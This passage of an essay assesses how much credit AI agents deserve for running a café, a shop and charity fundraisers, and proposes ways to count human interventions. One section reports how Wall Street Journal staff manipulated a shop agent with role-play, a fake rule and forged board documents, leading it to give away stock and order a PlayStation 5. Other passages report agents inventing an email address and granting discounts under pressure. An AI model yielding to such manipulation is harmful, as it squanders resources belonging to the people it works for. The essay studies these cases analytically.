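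Mona deserves more credit for opening a café than Luna does for opening a shop, at least as far as paperwork goes. According to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. For Luna's shop in San Francisco, people at Andon Labs got the permits.

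Day-to-day operations went worse. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, lists among Mona's purchases 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it missed the order, so the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks Mona forgets old orders once they no longer fit in the text the model can process at once.

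Mona runs about every 30 minutes to deal with its tasks and is dormant in between, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). The baristas have to handle anything that can't wait half an hour, so they supply judgement as well as labour, even when Mona has planned the day well.

By May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. The press drew opposite conclusions. Landymore's headline of 12 May described Mona as driving the café out of business, while PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) three days later. In late April, Business Today described Luna's shop in San Francisco as "reportedly profitable", although Luna was then forecasting a profit in three months and its founders thought even that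 unlikely.

The latest results are poor. In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the manager's tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, cost as much as the café took in or more, leaving nothing for the baristas' wages. Two people can easily serve ten customers, so the baristas aren't limiting sales. More likely causes are the manager's choices and the location, which Andon Labs leased and which one visitor walked past twice.

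### The same helper at two events

The AI Village allows a cleaner comparison, because the same person helped at two events on different terms. Larissa Schiavo read the agents' story aloud in the park in 2025. In June 2026, AI Digest's staff lent her to a group of agents as an organiser for a week, and this time gave her the right to push back on the agents' plans.

The 2025 agents recruited her themselves. She was a stranger, and they could not pay her or make her come, so getting her to turn up was their achievement. The 2026 agents had a helper from the start, so their event is no evidence that they could find one.

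The 2026 agents also had help with the venue from the start. Schiavo offered the venues and signed the rental. The signature was an enabling contribution, since an agent can't easily sign for a room and another adult could have signed instead. Offering the venues took judgement, because whoever draws up the list that agents choose from has already ruled out the places that are shut, too expensive or closed to the public. The 2025 agents had failed to do this. With $1,000 to spend, the 2026 agents may well have been able to find a room themselves, but they didn't have to.

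Fifteen guests came to the 2026 event, which had 70-odd sign-ups. The 2025 event drew a few more people, but most of them knew Schiavo, so the higher attendance doesn't mean the first group were better organisers. The 2026 sign-ups suggest that publicity reached far more people than in 2025, but most of them didn't attend.

The organiser's right to push back was sensible, since her experience would have been wasted if she had to carry out bad plans in silence. But it also makes the 2026 event harder to interpret because, as with the staff's vetoes on emails, outsiders can't see any poor ideas she talked the agents out of. Any account of what the agents decided should include her objections.

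### Is the agent like an employer?

People who give agents full credit for such projects often compare them to employers. Nobody thinks less of a restaurant owner for not cooking the food. The argument needs four premises:

1. A manager deserves credit for results that other people's hands produced.
2. The manager earns that credit by choosing the people, giving them their tasks and catching their mistakes.
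3. The manager answers for the result.
4. The agent does what the manager does.

The first premise is true, but credit for managing covers the difference between what the team did and what it would have done without the manager. If Carson would sell as many candles in a month with Luna switched off, Luna's management added little that month, though Luna would still deserve credit for setting up the shop.

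The second premise describes a good manager. Many human managers inherit their team and need head office's approval to fire anyone, and we still credit them with the shop's results, so Luna shouldn't lose credit for working under the same limits. But someone had to point out to Luna that a clerk had been late 17 times, which head office usually doesn't have to do for a human manager.

The fourth premise has to be checked case by case, and four questions cover most of it:

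| Question | 2025 event | 2026 event | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the helper? | Schiavo volunteered after an agent's tweet | AI Digest's staff | Luna |
| Who specified the task? | Agents | Staff set the goal and the terms; Schiavo offered the venues | Luna |
| Who noticed errors? | Schiavo, when a slide made no sense | Schiavo had the right to object | Often Andon Labs' staff or the clerks |
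| Who could refuse? | Schiavo, at any time | Schiavo | Andon Labs; in practice also the clerks |

Luna resembles an employer most on the first two questions. It picked the clerks and gave them their work, so it can fairly take credit for the physical work they did. It does badly on noticing errors, which is most of a remote manager's job. The 2026 agents fail the first question because they didn't choose who worked for them, so they are more like a client with a professional organiser on loan than an employer. The 2025 agents never employed Schiavo either, but they attracted her and told her what they needed, so they have a better claim to credit than the 2026 agents.

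The last question, whether the person could refuse, needs the most care. If a helper could refuse but helps anyway, that is evidence in the agent's favour, since the request must have been reasonable enough to accept. But when an operator can overrule the agent and sometimes does, the decisions that get carried out are partly the operator's. Carson's habit of ignoring some of Luna's instructions is closer to the second case. If he was right to ignore an instruction and stay at the counter, he deserves some of the credit for that afternoon's sales.

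The third premise fails for every agent here, because none of them bears the risk. Luna wrote that if the store fails, "it's my failure", but Andon Labs owes $270,000 in rent over three years however Luna performs. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a customer at the café got food poisoning. Even if Mona had ordered the food and chosen the supplier, it couldn't pay compensation or lose a licence it cared about. We admire restaurant owners partly because they risk their own money and reputation. An agent can deserve credit for choosing good staff and giving them sensible work, but whoever signed the lease deserves the credit for taking the risk.

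## What viewers, donors and customers contribute

The audience of a public agent experiment can play three roles. An *adviser* gives the agent an idea or a correction. An *obstructer* misleads the agent or uses up its time. A *source* supplies the result itself, such as donations to a fundraiser or purchases in a shop. One viewer can play all three roles, for example by pointing out a broken link, talking the agent into a word game and then donating £20.

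We can ask what an agent would have done without advice, obstruction or an operator's steering messages. The same question tells us little about donors and customers, because a fundraiser without donors raises nothing. Under this but-for test, donors get credit for every dollar, however good or bad the agent was. A more useful question is why they gave, and whether the agent supplied the reason. The AI Village offers the best evidence, because AI Digest set its agents almost the same fundraising goal twice, exactly a year apart.

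### The 2025 fundraiser

The first fundraiser began on 2 April 2025 with four agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. After briefly comparing cost estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell, they chose Helen Keller International, which gives children vitamin A. They aimed for $3,500, roughly what they thought it cost to save one life. Some supporters in the European Union couldn't donate through that charity's page, so the agents opened a second page for Malaria Consortium, with the same target.

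The campaign closed on 9 May. JustGiving's page *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* shows $1,481, and its page *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* shows $502.26, which AI Digest reports as $503. The total of $1,984 was 28% of the combined target.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It handled the donation page, the Twitter account and the press release, and held a question-and-answer session. It also wrote a series of tweets in which a mosquito company's executives panic about malaria donations. AI Digest credits those tweets with the campaign's best engagement.

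The other agents contributed less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to set up a donation page while 3.7 succeeded, and later got stuck repeatedly announcing that it would soon format a press release. o1 was trying to earn enough standing to post on Reddit when the site suspended it as a bot. Among the replacements, o3 made images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found a way to share one with the others after the whole team had failed to do so through Google Drive.

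### What viewers did in the chat

Viewers could write to the agents throughout this fundraiser, and some spent a lot of time getting the agents unstuck. Several agents kept typing an email's subject into the recipient field, and people kept explaining the mistake. According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, someone called Zak finally got that agent past a sharing form by telling it to "just add the email addresses, nothing else". AI Digest gives only the first name, so it's unclear whether the credit belongs to a viewer or a member of staff.

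In another case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a full thank-you email to the donors, then made up an address to send it to. A person had to tell it that the address didn't exist. This kept the agent from trying to fix an email that could never arrive, but it probably didn't add to the total.

Some of the viewers' coaching was bad. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot", they insisted that clicking it was the agent's own decision. The agent tried several times and concluded each time that it couldn't pass the check.

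Viewers also distracted the agents. On the first day a viewer called PracticalSlug asked o1 to play Wordle, and o1's first guess was "CRADH". Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a version of the arcade game Arkanoid for an Italian viewer. Other viewers got the agents to plan a trip to Warsaw and to try to create an OnlyFans page, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet briefly looked into a connection between effective altruism and the video game maker EA Sports. AI Digest had to bring in chat moderation earlier than planned.

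The agents ran for only about two hours a day, so an hour spent on a game took up half of one agent's working day. Building Arkanoid may mostly have taken time from paperwork rather than fundraising, since Tekofsky reports that the agents often spent much of their time on documents and progress trackers without any prompting from viewers. The viewer who asked for the game may also have donated, in which case building it was one of the more effective things the agent did that week.

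### The 2026 fundraiser

On the Village's first anniversary, AI Digest gave the fundraising goal to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other agents worked on something else in a separate chat room, which kept the team about as large as in 2025. The four raised money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF), with no viewers in the chat and with limits on writing to strangers.

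The agents first planned to finish on 10 April, when gemini-3-1-pro (2026) reported $235 from six donors in *FINAL COUNTDOWN*. The campaign ran for about two more weeks and ended with $510 from 17 donors, an average of $30. Donors gave $505 of the total through the agents' page on the donation site Every.org. The other $5 came through MSF's own site, as gemini-3-1-pro explains in *1 HOUR WARNING*.

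These agents produced much more than the 2025 team. Besides the videos and games, they built a 29-page campaign website, according to AI Digest.

They also had one very attentive human adviser, a supporter called Minuteandone, who suggested a game, told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, and noticed that the links under a video were cut off. Minuteandone also objected that a tool on the website for generating thank-you letters felt like lying, because the letters weren't personal and didn't come from the agents. The agents fixed the faults each time. They decided what to build and built it, but they relied on a stranger to catch faults that a careful campaigner would have caught before publishing.

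It is uncertain how much money this advice brought in. The total stood at $350 from 14 donors when gemini-3-1-pro (2026) announced a video in *New YouTube Video*. Only three more people gave after that. They gave $160 between them, well above the average, but nothing connects their gifts to the video. One of the last donors already knew of the project, having earlier vouched for Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

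Other advice seems to have changed little. AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* describes a comment by an outsider called traverse, who argued that people trust AI agents more after coming across them independently in several places. The agents replied that they were "actively relying on this strategy", but they were already posting on five sites. The encounters also weren't really independent, since all the posts came from one team.

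Most of the promotion reached other AIs. Tekofsky mentions ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, where Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. On Twitter, where the agents could have reached people, GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's account had reached 177 after three weeks in 2025.

Promotion to AIs could still bring in money if an AI passed the request to its user. Minuteandone suggested the line "Tell your human to donate to MSF", and Gemini put it in an appeal. At least one gift came roughly this way. On the agents' donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), one donor signed as a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and "his principal Evan". The pair had met the Village's agents earlier, when the agents' goal was to act as an embassy to outsiders.

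People on human sites were less welcoming. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who appeared to be a moderator warned that the posts might be spam and added that nobody had made clear what MSF had to do with effective altruism. A reader had also responded to the 2025 agents' last-day appeal there by advising people to consider not donating through JustGiving, citing a news report about the site's fees. Both comments were reasonable, though they may have cost the campaigns money.

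### Why the second fundraiser raised less

Tekofsky attributes the lower total mainly to a less excited audience. In Tekofsky's view, interest fell because viewers could no longer talk to the agents and because an AI-run fundraiser was less new, since many people were by then using agents at work.

These are sensible reasons from someone who watched both runs, but many other things changed as well:

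| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 (17 and 9 on the two pages) | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |
| Agents | Four at a time, three of them replaced | Four, with two more in the last days |
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | MSF |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Messages to strangers | Unrestricted | Only with staff approval |
| Length | 38 days, about two hours per weekday | About three weeks, four hours per weekday |

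The 2025 donor numbers come from the agents' last-day appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, and anyone who gave to both charities counts twice.

The totals are hard to compare because the 2025 campaign ran longer, but a note in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory gives figures from three weeks in. On 23 April 2025, the agents had raised about $1,700 from about 20 donors, compared with $510 from 17 donors after three weeks in 2026. An agent wrote the note and its figures don't quite add up, but its total for Helen Keller International is consistent with the final total on JustGiving.

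Over the same number of days, almost as many people gave in 2026 as in 2025, but they gave about $30 each instead of about $85. Since the number of donors hardly fell, a smaller audience doesn't easily explain the drop in donations. Tekofsky could still be right, because excited people may give more, and the 2026 agents worked twice as many hours a day to reach their 17 donors.

The choice of charity could also explain the smaller gifts. The 2025 agents chose charities that GiveWell recommends, which appeal to effective altruists, some of whom give large sums. But MSF doesn't always attract small gifts. *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)*, the charity's page on Every.org, lists another fundraiser, NetHackathon X, which raised $1,050 from 15 supporters, an average of $70. With so few donors, one or two large gifts in 2025 could also account for much of the difference.

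Binksmith reported $300 in donations after the first week. In a memory saved around mid-April, when GPT-4.1 and o1 were both in the Village, one agent recorded a total of $400, according to AI Digest. Unless that memory was out of date, about $1,300 of the final $1,984 arrived in roughly the ten days before 23 April.

After that the donations nearly stopped. In the last 16 days Helen Keller International gained one donor and $30, and Malaria Consortium gained about $250. The chat was still open, so that alone was not enough to keep donations coming. Perhaps the people following the project had already given what they wanted to. If the mosquito tweets all came as late as the one that AI Digest dates, which is from day 35, they can't have brought in much of the money either.

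To separate the agents' effect from the audience's, we would need four results: the old agents with the 2025 audience, the new agents with the 2026 audience, and each set of agents with the other's audience. We have only the first two. If we assume that the newer agents would have raised at least as much as the older ones under the same conditions, the other changes together reduced the total by at least $1,474. Those changes include the charity, the approval rule, the shorter run and the changed internet as well as the audience. The assumption may also be wrong, because agents that are better at building websites may be worse at reaching potential donors. The two results are good evidence that more capable agents don't automatically raise more money, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to the audience.

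Tekofsky doesn't claim otherwise, and she points out that nobody can repeat the first AI-run fundraiser, because it has already happened.

### Why the donors gave

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory lists four gifts to Malaria Consortium by 23 April 2025. Two came from ImaginativeLocust, who gave £20, and HorribleSwan, who gave €50 and wrote "Good job Claude!" Both names combine an adjective and an animal, as PracticalSlug does, so these donors were probably viewers from the chat. Their gifts made up about a third of the money on the Malaria Consortium page at the time. The page existed because people in the EU had wanted to give before the agents had a way for them to do so.

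In 2026, the donor who signed with Claude Opus 4.6 and the one who had vouched for Gemini's account had both dealt with the agents before. Of the ten donors in the two lists, four had probably been in contact with the agents or their chat before giving. Nobody has published this information for the other 33 donors, so the true proportion could be much higher or lower.

It is harder to tell whether people gave because an AI asked. Seven of the ten donors left a message, and all seven wrote about the agents. One called them "trailblazers of a great experiment" and another wrote "Anything that thinks is my brother." Only two also praised the charity. This suggests that the agents were a large part of the appeal, but the evidence is limited, because people who sponsor a friend's marathon also tend to write to the friend, not about the charity.

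A donor might also have given the same money to another good cause if the agents had never asked. For example, someone who regularly gives to charities that GiveWell recommends could have made that month's donation through the agents' page. In that case, $1,984 still passed through the pages, but the agents added less than that to what charities received overall.

### Customers who cost a shop money

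Project Vend's customers contributed to its first losses as well as its sales. Anthropic's employees became enthusiastic about tungsten cubes, dense blocks of metal with little practical use. Claudius, which tended to accommodate customers, quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. According to Anthropic, the shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Customers also persuaded it on Slack to give them discount codes, and it gave away a cube and a bag of chips.

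The employees' enthusiasm did not have to lead to a loss. People who want a metal cube for fun will often pay a good price, and in the second phase Claudius's colleague Clothius made a profit on some types of cube. So the customers deserve credit for the demand, but the poor pricing was Claudius's fault. Both share the blame for the discounts, because customers who like a shop don't usually spend weeks testing how much it will give away, and a competent shopkeeper would have refused anyway.

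In the second phase, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its "CEO", Seymour Cash, were ready to agree, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds. Then another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans contracts of this kind, and Cash cancelled the deal. One member of the audience had led the agents into trouble, perhaps unknowingly, and another got them out, so the shop's profits were unaffected. Without the warning, the agents would probably have made an illegal deal.

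Novelty helped the fundraiser but hurt the shop. Curious people donated to the fundraiser, and donations fell as they lost interest. At Anthropic, curiosity led employees to test the shop with tricks, and Anthropic reports that this slowed down after many months as an AI-run shop came to seem normal. That should have helped the shop's profits. Part of the change in both results therefore came from people getting used to the agents, rather than from agents getting worse at fundraising or better at shopkeeping.

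### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

Anthropic wanted new people to try to trick Claudius, so in November 2025 it put a version of the shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. The reporter Joanna Stern ran the trial for three weeks and described it in an article that To Vima, a Greek newspaper, republished. The shop was a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. Stern stocked it and logged its contents, since the agent had no other way to track them.

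The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It stuck to its rules while only a handful of people were in its Slack channel. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Over more than 140 messages, Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all, meant to last one day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius it was breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. When he demanded that it stop charging for goods, all prices fell to zero. Claudius also ordered a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them away. It ended more than $1,000 in the red.

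A week in, Anthropic brought in the second version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as CEO. The new version stopped the giveaway and for a while refused to lower prices. Long came back with a forged document that described the shop as a public-benefit company whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement", and notes of a board meeting that had suspended Cash's powers. Claudius passed these on to Cash, who eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

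By the definition used earlier, most of this failure was human-driven, since the shop would probably not have given away its stock without Long and Barry. The operators may share some responsibility. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the article, explains that Claudius started with $1,000 and at first needed a person's approval for every order. Later it could spend up to $80 per purchase without approval. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so if the limit applied, a person must have approved the order.

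Still, the journalists could only do this because Claudius was gullible. A competent person in its place would have asked Barry to show the rule, or phoned the shop's owner, and the journalists would have paid the normal price for their snacks. That comparison is a fair test of who deserves the blame, and it shows that the loss required both the tricks and an agent that believed them.

This trial gives better evidence of an audience's effect than the two fundraisers do, because the first version had a small audience and then, within days, a large one, while the model and the shop stayed the same. The newcomers' intentions explain part of the change, but their numbers may also have mattered. Anthropic and Andon Labs said Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window, the text the model can take in at once, had filled up with instructions and conversations. Seventy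 people chatting about ordinary orders might have caused some of the same damage. Anthropic also said the model in this shop had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use, so a shop running on a customer's version of Claude might have held out longer.

### Is attracting interest the fundraiser's job?

A defender of the agents' record could object that the 2025 donors' curiosity shouldn't count against the agents, because fundraisers are supposed to get people interested. A man who raises money by shaving off his beard still gets credit for it, even if the donors came to watch. Likewise, if people gave because they enjoyed watching AI agents, the agents would still deserve credit for the donations.

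The objection is right about interest that the agents created. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a Twitter following and wrote the tweets about mosquitoes. The agents also showed some skill in noticing their own novelty and building an appeal around it, since the Malaria Consortium page advertised a "first-of-its-kind AI-led fundraising initiative".

But the man with the beard grew it and decided to shave it off, whereas the agents' novelty came from other people's decisions and from timing. Kokotajlo proposed the Village, AI Digest streamed and publicized it, and nobody had run such a fundraiser before. Any four models in their place in April 2025 would have been just as new. The novelty is therefore not evidence of whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a good fundraiser, though it may explain a good part of the $1,984. The 2026 agents were much less novel and raised less despite producing more, which is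 what we would expect if novelty mattered more than output. That evidence is weak, for the reasons above.

A better reply on the agents' behalf is that people also raise money from audiences they didn't earn by fundraising. Most people who run a marathon for charity collect from friends, relatives and colleagues, and we still credit them with the full amount. AI Digest's followers could be the agents' equivalent. But a runner's friends would probably not sponsor a stranger who took over the same page, whereas the Village's followers might have given to any agents AI Digest presented, or even to the staff. If so, the audience belonged to the project, and the agents contributed a page, a cause and an occasion to donate.

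## What to count, and per what

AI Digest describes the Village's agents as working "almost entirely autonomously", which leaves outsiders to guess how much people were involved. Outsiders could judge for themselves if operators published seven counts for each run, covering most of the ways people can affect a result once the run has started.

| Count | Counting rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steering messages, by type | Each separate correction, explanation, encouragement, strategic instruction or veto that operators send after the kickoff, including changes to standing instructions | In April 2026 Binksmith corrected the fundraising target and introduced the approval rule together, which makes two entries |
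| Scaffold fixes | Each change to the model, prompts, tools or memory during the run, with its date, marked as a repair or a solution | Joel Zhang gave Gemini a pathfinder on 14 April 2025 |
| Restarts and abandoned runs | Every start with the same goal, including returns to a saved position and runs the operators never announced | Zhang reset his run of 17 May 2025 five days later |
| Suggestions received, adopted and decisive | Each outsider's proposal that reached the agent, then those it acted on, then those without which the outcome would probably have failed | A supporter's tip that GPT-5.4 could open a YouTube channel was received and adopted, but probably not decisive |
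| Tasks people did | Each task with the hours it took, marked as hands or judgement | A clerk who shelves stock supplies hands; one who decides to ignore the agent's request supplies judgement |
| Approvals and refusals | Each request for permission, marked approved, refused or unanswered, with the waiting time | If an agent proposes ten emails and staff refuse four, the entry is six and four |
| Money, sales or guests from insiders | Each donor, customer or guest, listed under their closest link to the project before the run: operator, contact of an operator or helper, existing follower, stranger, or unknown | Larissa Schiavo already knew most of the guests at the 2025 park event |

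The first count leaves out the kickoff because every run has one. Operators should publish the kickoff in full, because otherwise they could lower their count by moving advice into it.

Suggestions need all three numbers. An agent that adopts three ideas out of a hundred has been selective, while one that adopts three out of three may just be obedient. Only proposals addressed to the agent should count. Binksmith says the agents have "probably" invented their own strategies since the chat closed, with the caveat that they still browse the internet and receive email. Emailed advice should count if the agent opened it, but ideas on public web pages shouldn't, because an agent sees too many of them for the count to be meaningful.

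An approval should count only if the agent asked for it. Operators who only watch, as Andon Market's founders often do, should report that separately.

For the first Project Vend shop, the insiders' share was 100%, since all the customers worked for Anthropic. Its sales therefore don't show that Claudius could attract customers. Operators should report the insiders' share of both people and money, because one staff member's friend could be 5% of the donors and give half the total. They can do this without naming anyone.

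### Dividing by hours or by agents

In mid-2026 the Village ran for 20 hours a week, and the staff typically sent a kickoff message and one to four others. That makes two to five messages a week, which can look like close supervision or hardly any:

| Divided by | Two messages a week | Five messages a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of running | One per 10 hours | One per 4 hours |
| 300 agent-hours (15 agents) | One per 150 agent-hours | One per 60 agent-hours |
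| 1,080 agent-hours (27 agents, 40 hours a week) | One per 540 agent-hours | One per 216 agent-hours |

The last row uses the later, larger Village, with 27 agents running eight hours a day, and assumes a five-day week and the same number of staff messages. By this measure the agents became 3.6 times more independent, although the number of messages stayed the same.

Dividing by agent-hours is also misleading because the staff write in a group chat, and a message that all 15 agents read has steered 15 agents. Counting each reader gives 30 to 75 messages received in 300 agent-hours, or one per 4 to 10 agent-hours, so the number of agents cancels out. The real figure is somewhere between counting each message once and counting it 15 times, because the staff usually split the agents into two chat rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest.

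Agent-hours make sense as the denominator when each agent works alone and each message goes to one agent. Even then, idle time lowers the number of messages per agent-hour, so the nights that Claudius and its AI "CEO" spent chatting would have made the shop look less supervised.

The right denominator depends on the claim. "The agents raised $510" describes a single outcome, so readers need the total number of interventions behind it, not a rate. A claim that agents need little supervision is about people's time, so operators should compare the hours they spent supervising with the hours the agents ran. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio doesn't measure supervision, because the human workdays include everything the researchers did, much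 of it unrelated to watching agents.

### A scale for severity

No denominator can make up for the fact that interventions differ in weight. The instruction to use a public park probably saved the 2025 event, while many other messages changed nothing. Operators could rate each entry on a four-level scale:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent ignored it or was already doing it | An outsider advised the 2026 fundraisers to post in several places, which they were already doing |
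| 1 | It saved time, but the outcome would probably have been the same | The boulder tool, if Gemini would have solved the last two puzzles without it |
| 2 | The outcome would probably have happened anyway, but smaller, later or worse | Schiavo noticed a faulty slide during the reading, and the agents fixed it |
| 3 | The outcome would probably have failed without it | The park instruction |

"Probably" means more likely than not. When the claim is about an amount, almost any useful message changes the amount a little, so a sensible rule is to give level 3 only if more than half the amount would be missing without the message.

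A message's level depends on the claim being assessed. The park instruction is level 3 for "the agents held an event in June" and level 0 for "the agents wrote a story". The level needs to appear next to the type of help, because a level 3 entry marked "hands", such as Schiavo's signature on the 2026 rental, reduces the agent's credit far less than one marked "judgement".

Nobody should add the levels up, because three messages that each saved an hour don't equal one that rescued the project. Operators should report how many entries are at each level and describe every level 3 entry in words. If several messages made the same point, like the corrections about o3's contact list, operators should also rate the group as a whole.

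These ratings are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and people guess differently once they know the result. Operators could reduce the problem by writing down a forecast when they step in, such as "without this we don't expect a venue by the end of June". Someone outside the project could later rate the same entries without seeing the operators' ratings.

### What California learned from self-driving cars

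California has tried publishing a similar count. From 2014 it required companies to report every year how often their self-driving test cars "disengaged", meaning that the self-driving system switched off or a person took over. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to explain each cause in language a non-technical person could follow. They also had to report who or what ended the self-driving (the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and how many miles each car drove each month. The same information would be useful for agents.

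Miles driven turned out to be essential for comparing self-driving companies. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* cites 124 failures in 2016 for Waymo, Google's self-driving project, and 178 for Delphi. But Waymo had driven 635,868 miles and Delphi 3,125, so Waymo's cars failed about once every 5,100 miles and Delphi's about once every 18. The nine companies that tested on the state's roads that year reported 2,578 disengagements in total, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo had under 5% of them despite driving over 95% of the miles.

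Even with a good denominator, disengagement rates were hard to compare. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* explains that companies differed in what they classed as a disengagement, and that safety drivers often took over because of a worry that proved unfounded. An earlier post on the same blog, *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, calls the number a "messy statistic" because disengagements also differ in importance. In 2019 Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and General Motors-backed Cruise averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). Slightly different instructions to safety drivers could easily produce that gap of about 8%.

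The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objected to the incentives. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, he calls comparing companies' rates "worse than meaningless" and explains that he would game them by driving lots of easy freeway miles in California and doing his real testing elsewhere. The law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes Waymo as saying that the metric "does not provide relevant insights". Companies had an obvious reason to criticize reports that made them publish their failures, but Smith, who didn't have that reason, agreed with them about comparisons.

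Counts of takeovers also miss failures in which nobody intervened. Consumer Watchdog found that Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements in two separate months. A car can crash without anyone taking over, and an agent whose operators leave it to fail will likewise have no interventions on its record. The Village's agents needed few messages during their week of kindness in 2025 until strangers complained about their emails. A low number of interventions therefore means little unless the outcome is reported with it.

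The reports also had limited coverage. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), a press release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, lists what they left out, including tests in other states, simulations, and cars operating under a deployment permit. It adds that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", although for years many people had used them to compare companies.

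The department has now dropped the count. It updated its rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. But the text of the old rule covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. Since the department's description differs from its own rule, it is unsurprising that companies also differed about what counted.

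For cars with a test driver, companies must now report only takeovers in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. They choose the cause from a fixed list, describe it in plain language and report every month, even when there were no failures.

That fix is reasonable for a safety regulator but would be wrong for agents. A routine takeover may be weak evidence of danger, but it still means a person did part of the job. Anyone assigning credit should count all interventions and use the severity levels to separate out the trivial ones.

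The new rule also gives companies more discretion, since they have to judge whether a driver was responding to a malfunction or just being careful. The industry asked for this change. An AI agent's operator that reported only the interventions it considered important would have the same discretion.

### How AI companies count interventions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among the company's own staff using Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Reporting both measures was a good choice, because interventions could also have fallen if people had given up on the agent.

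Counting interventions per session is a weak measure because a session can be any length. If, for example, sessions lasted two hours in August and one hour in December, interventions would have risen from 2.7 to 3.3 an hour. Claude also classified the difficulty and success of the tasks, so a model was evaluating a model's work.

Anthropic's data on all Claude Code users show why one type of count isn't enough. New users let Claude run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Supervision would seem to be disappearing if you counted only approvals, and increasing if you counted only interruptions. Anthropic thinks people move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Village's staff seem to have gone partly the other way,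 from an open chat to fewer messages and a formal approval rule.

The reasons for interrupting also matter. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 14% are not evidence that the agent was failing, because the person either already had enough help to continue alone (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%).

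OpenAI published a simpler figure in September 2026. Over the previous six months, more than half of its researchers' successful agent tasks estimated to take a person 4–8 hours involved at least one intervention.

The figure shows that people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks, but not how often the agents needed that help. OpenAI does say that agents still require significant human steering, but some of those tasks would have succeeded anyway, and "one or more" counts a task with a single reminder the same as one with twenty corrections. The figure also leaves out failed tasks. If people stepped in on most of those too, interventions may mostly be a sign of a hard task, but if they stepped in on very few, the help looks much more valuable. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which was sensible for a success rate but may have removed many of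 the messier cases.

Even so, the figure is more informative than most claims about public experiments, because it links the interventions to tasks whose size and outcome are stated. If OpenAI had graded the interventions by severity, it could have said in how many tasks the help was decisive.

### Percentages and labels

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. People could offer ideas, check results and give feedback, but the AI was supposed to do the coding, figures and writing, according to the Agents4Science website. Papers that relied heavily on laboratory experiments by human authors were not eligible.

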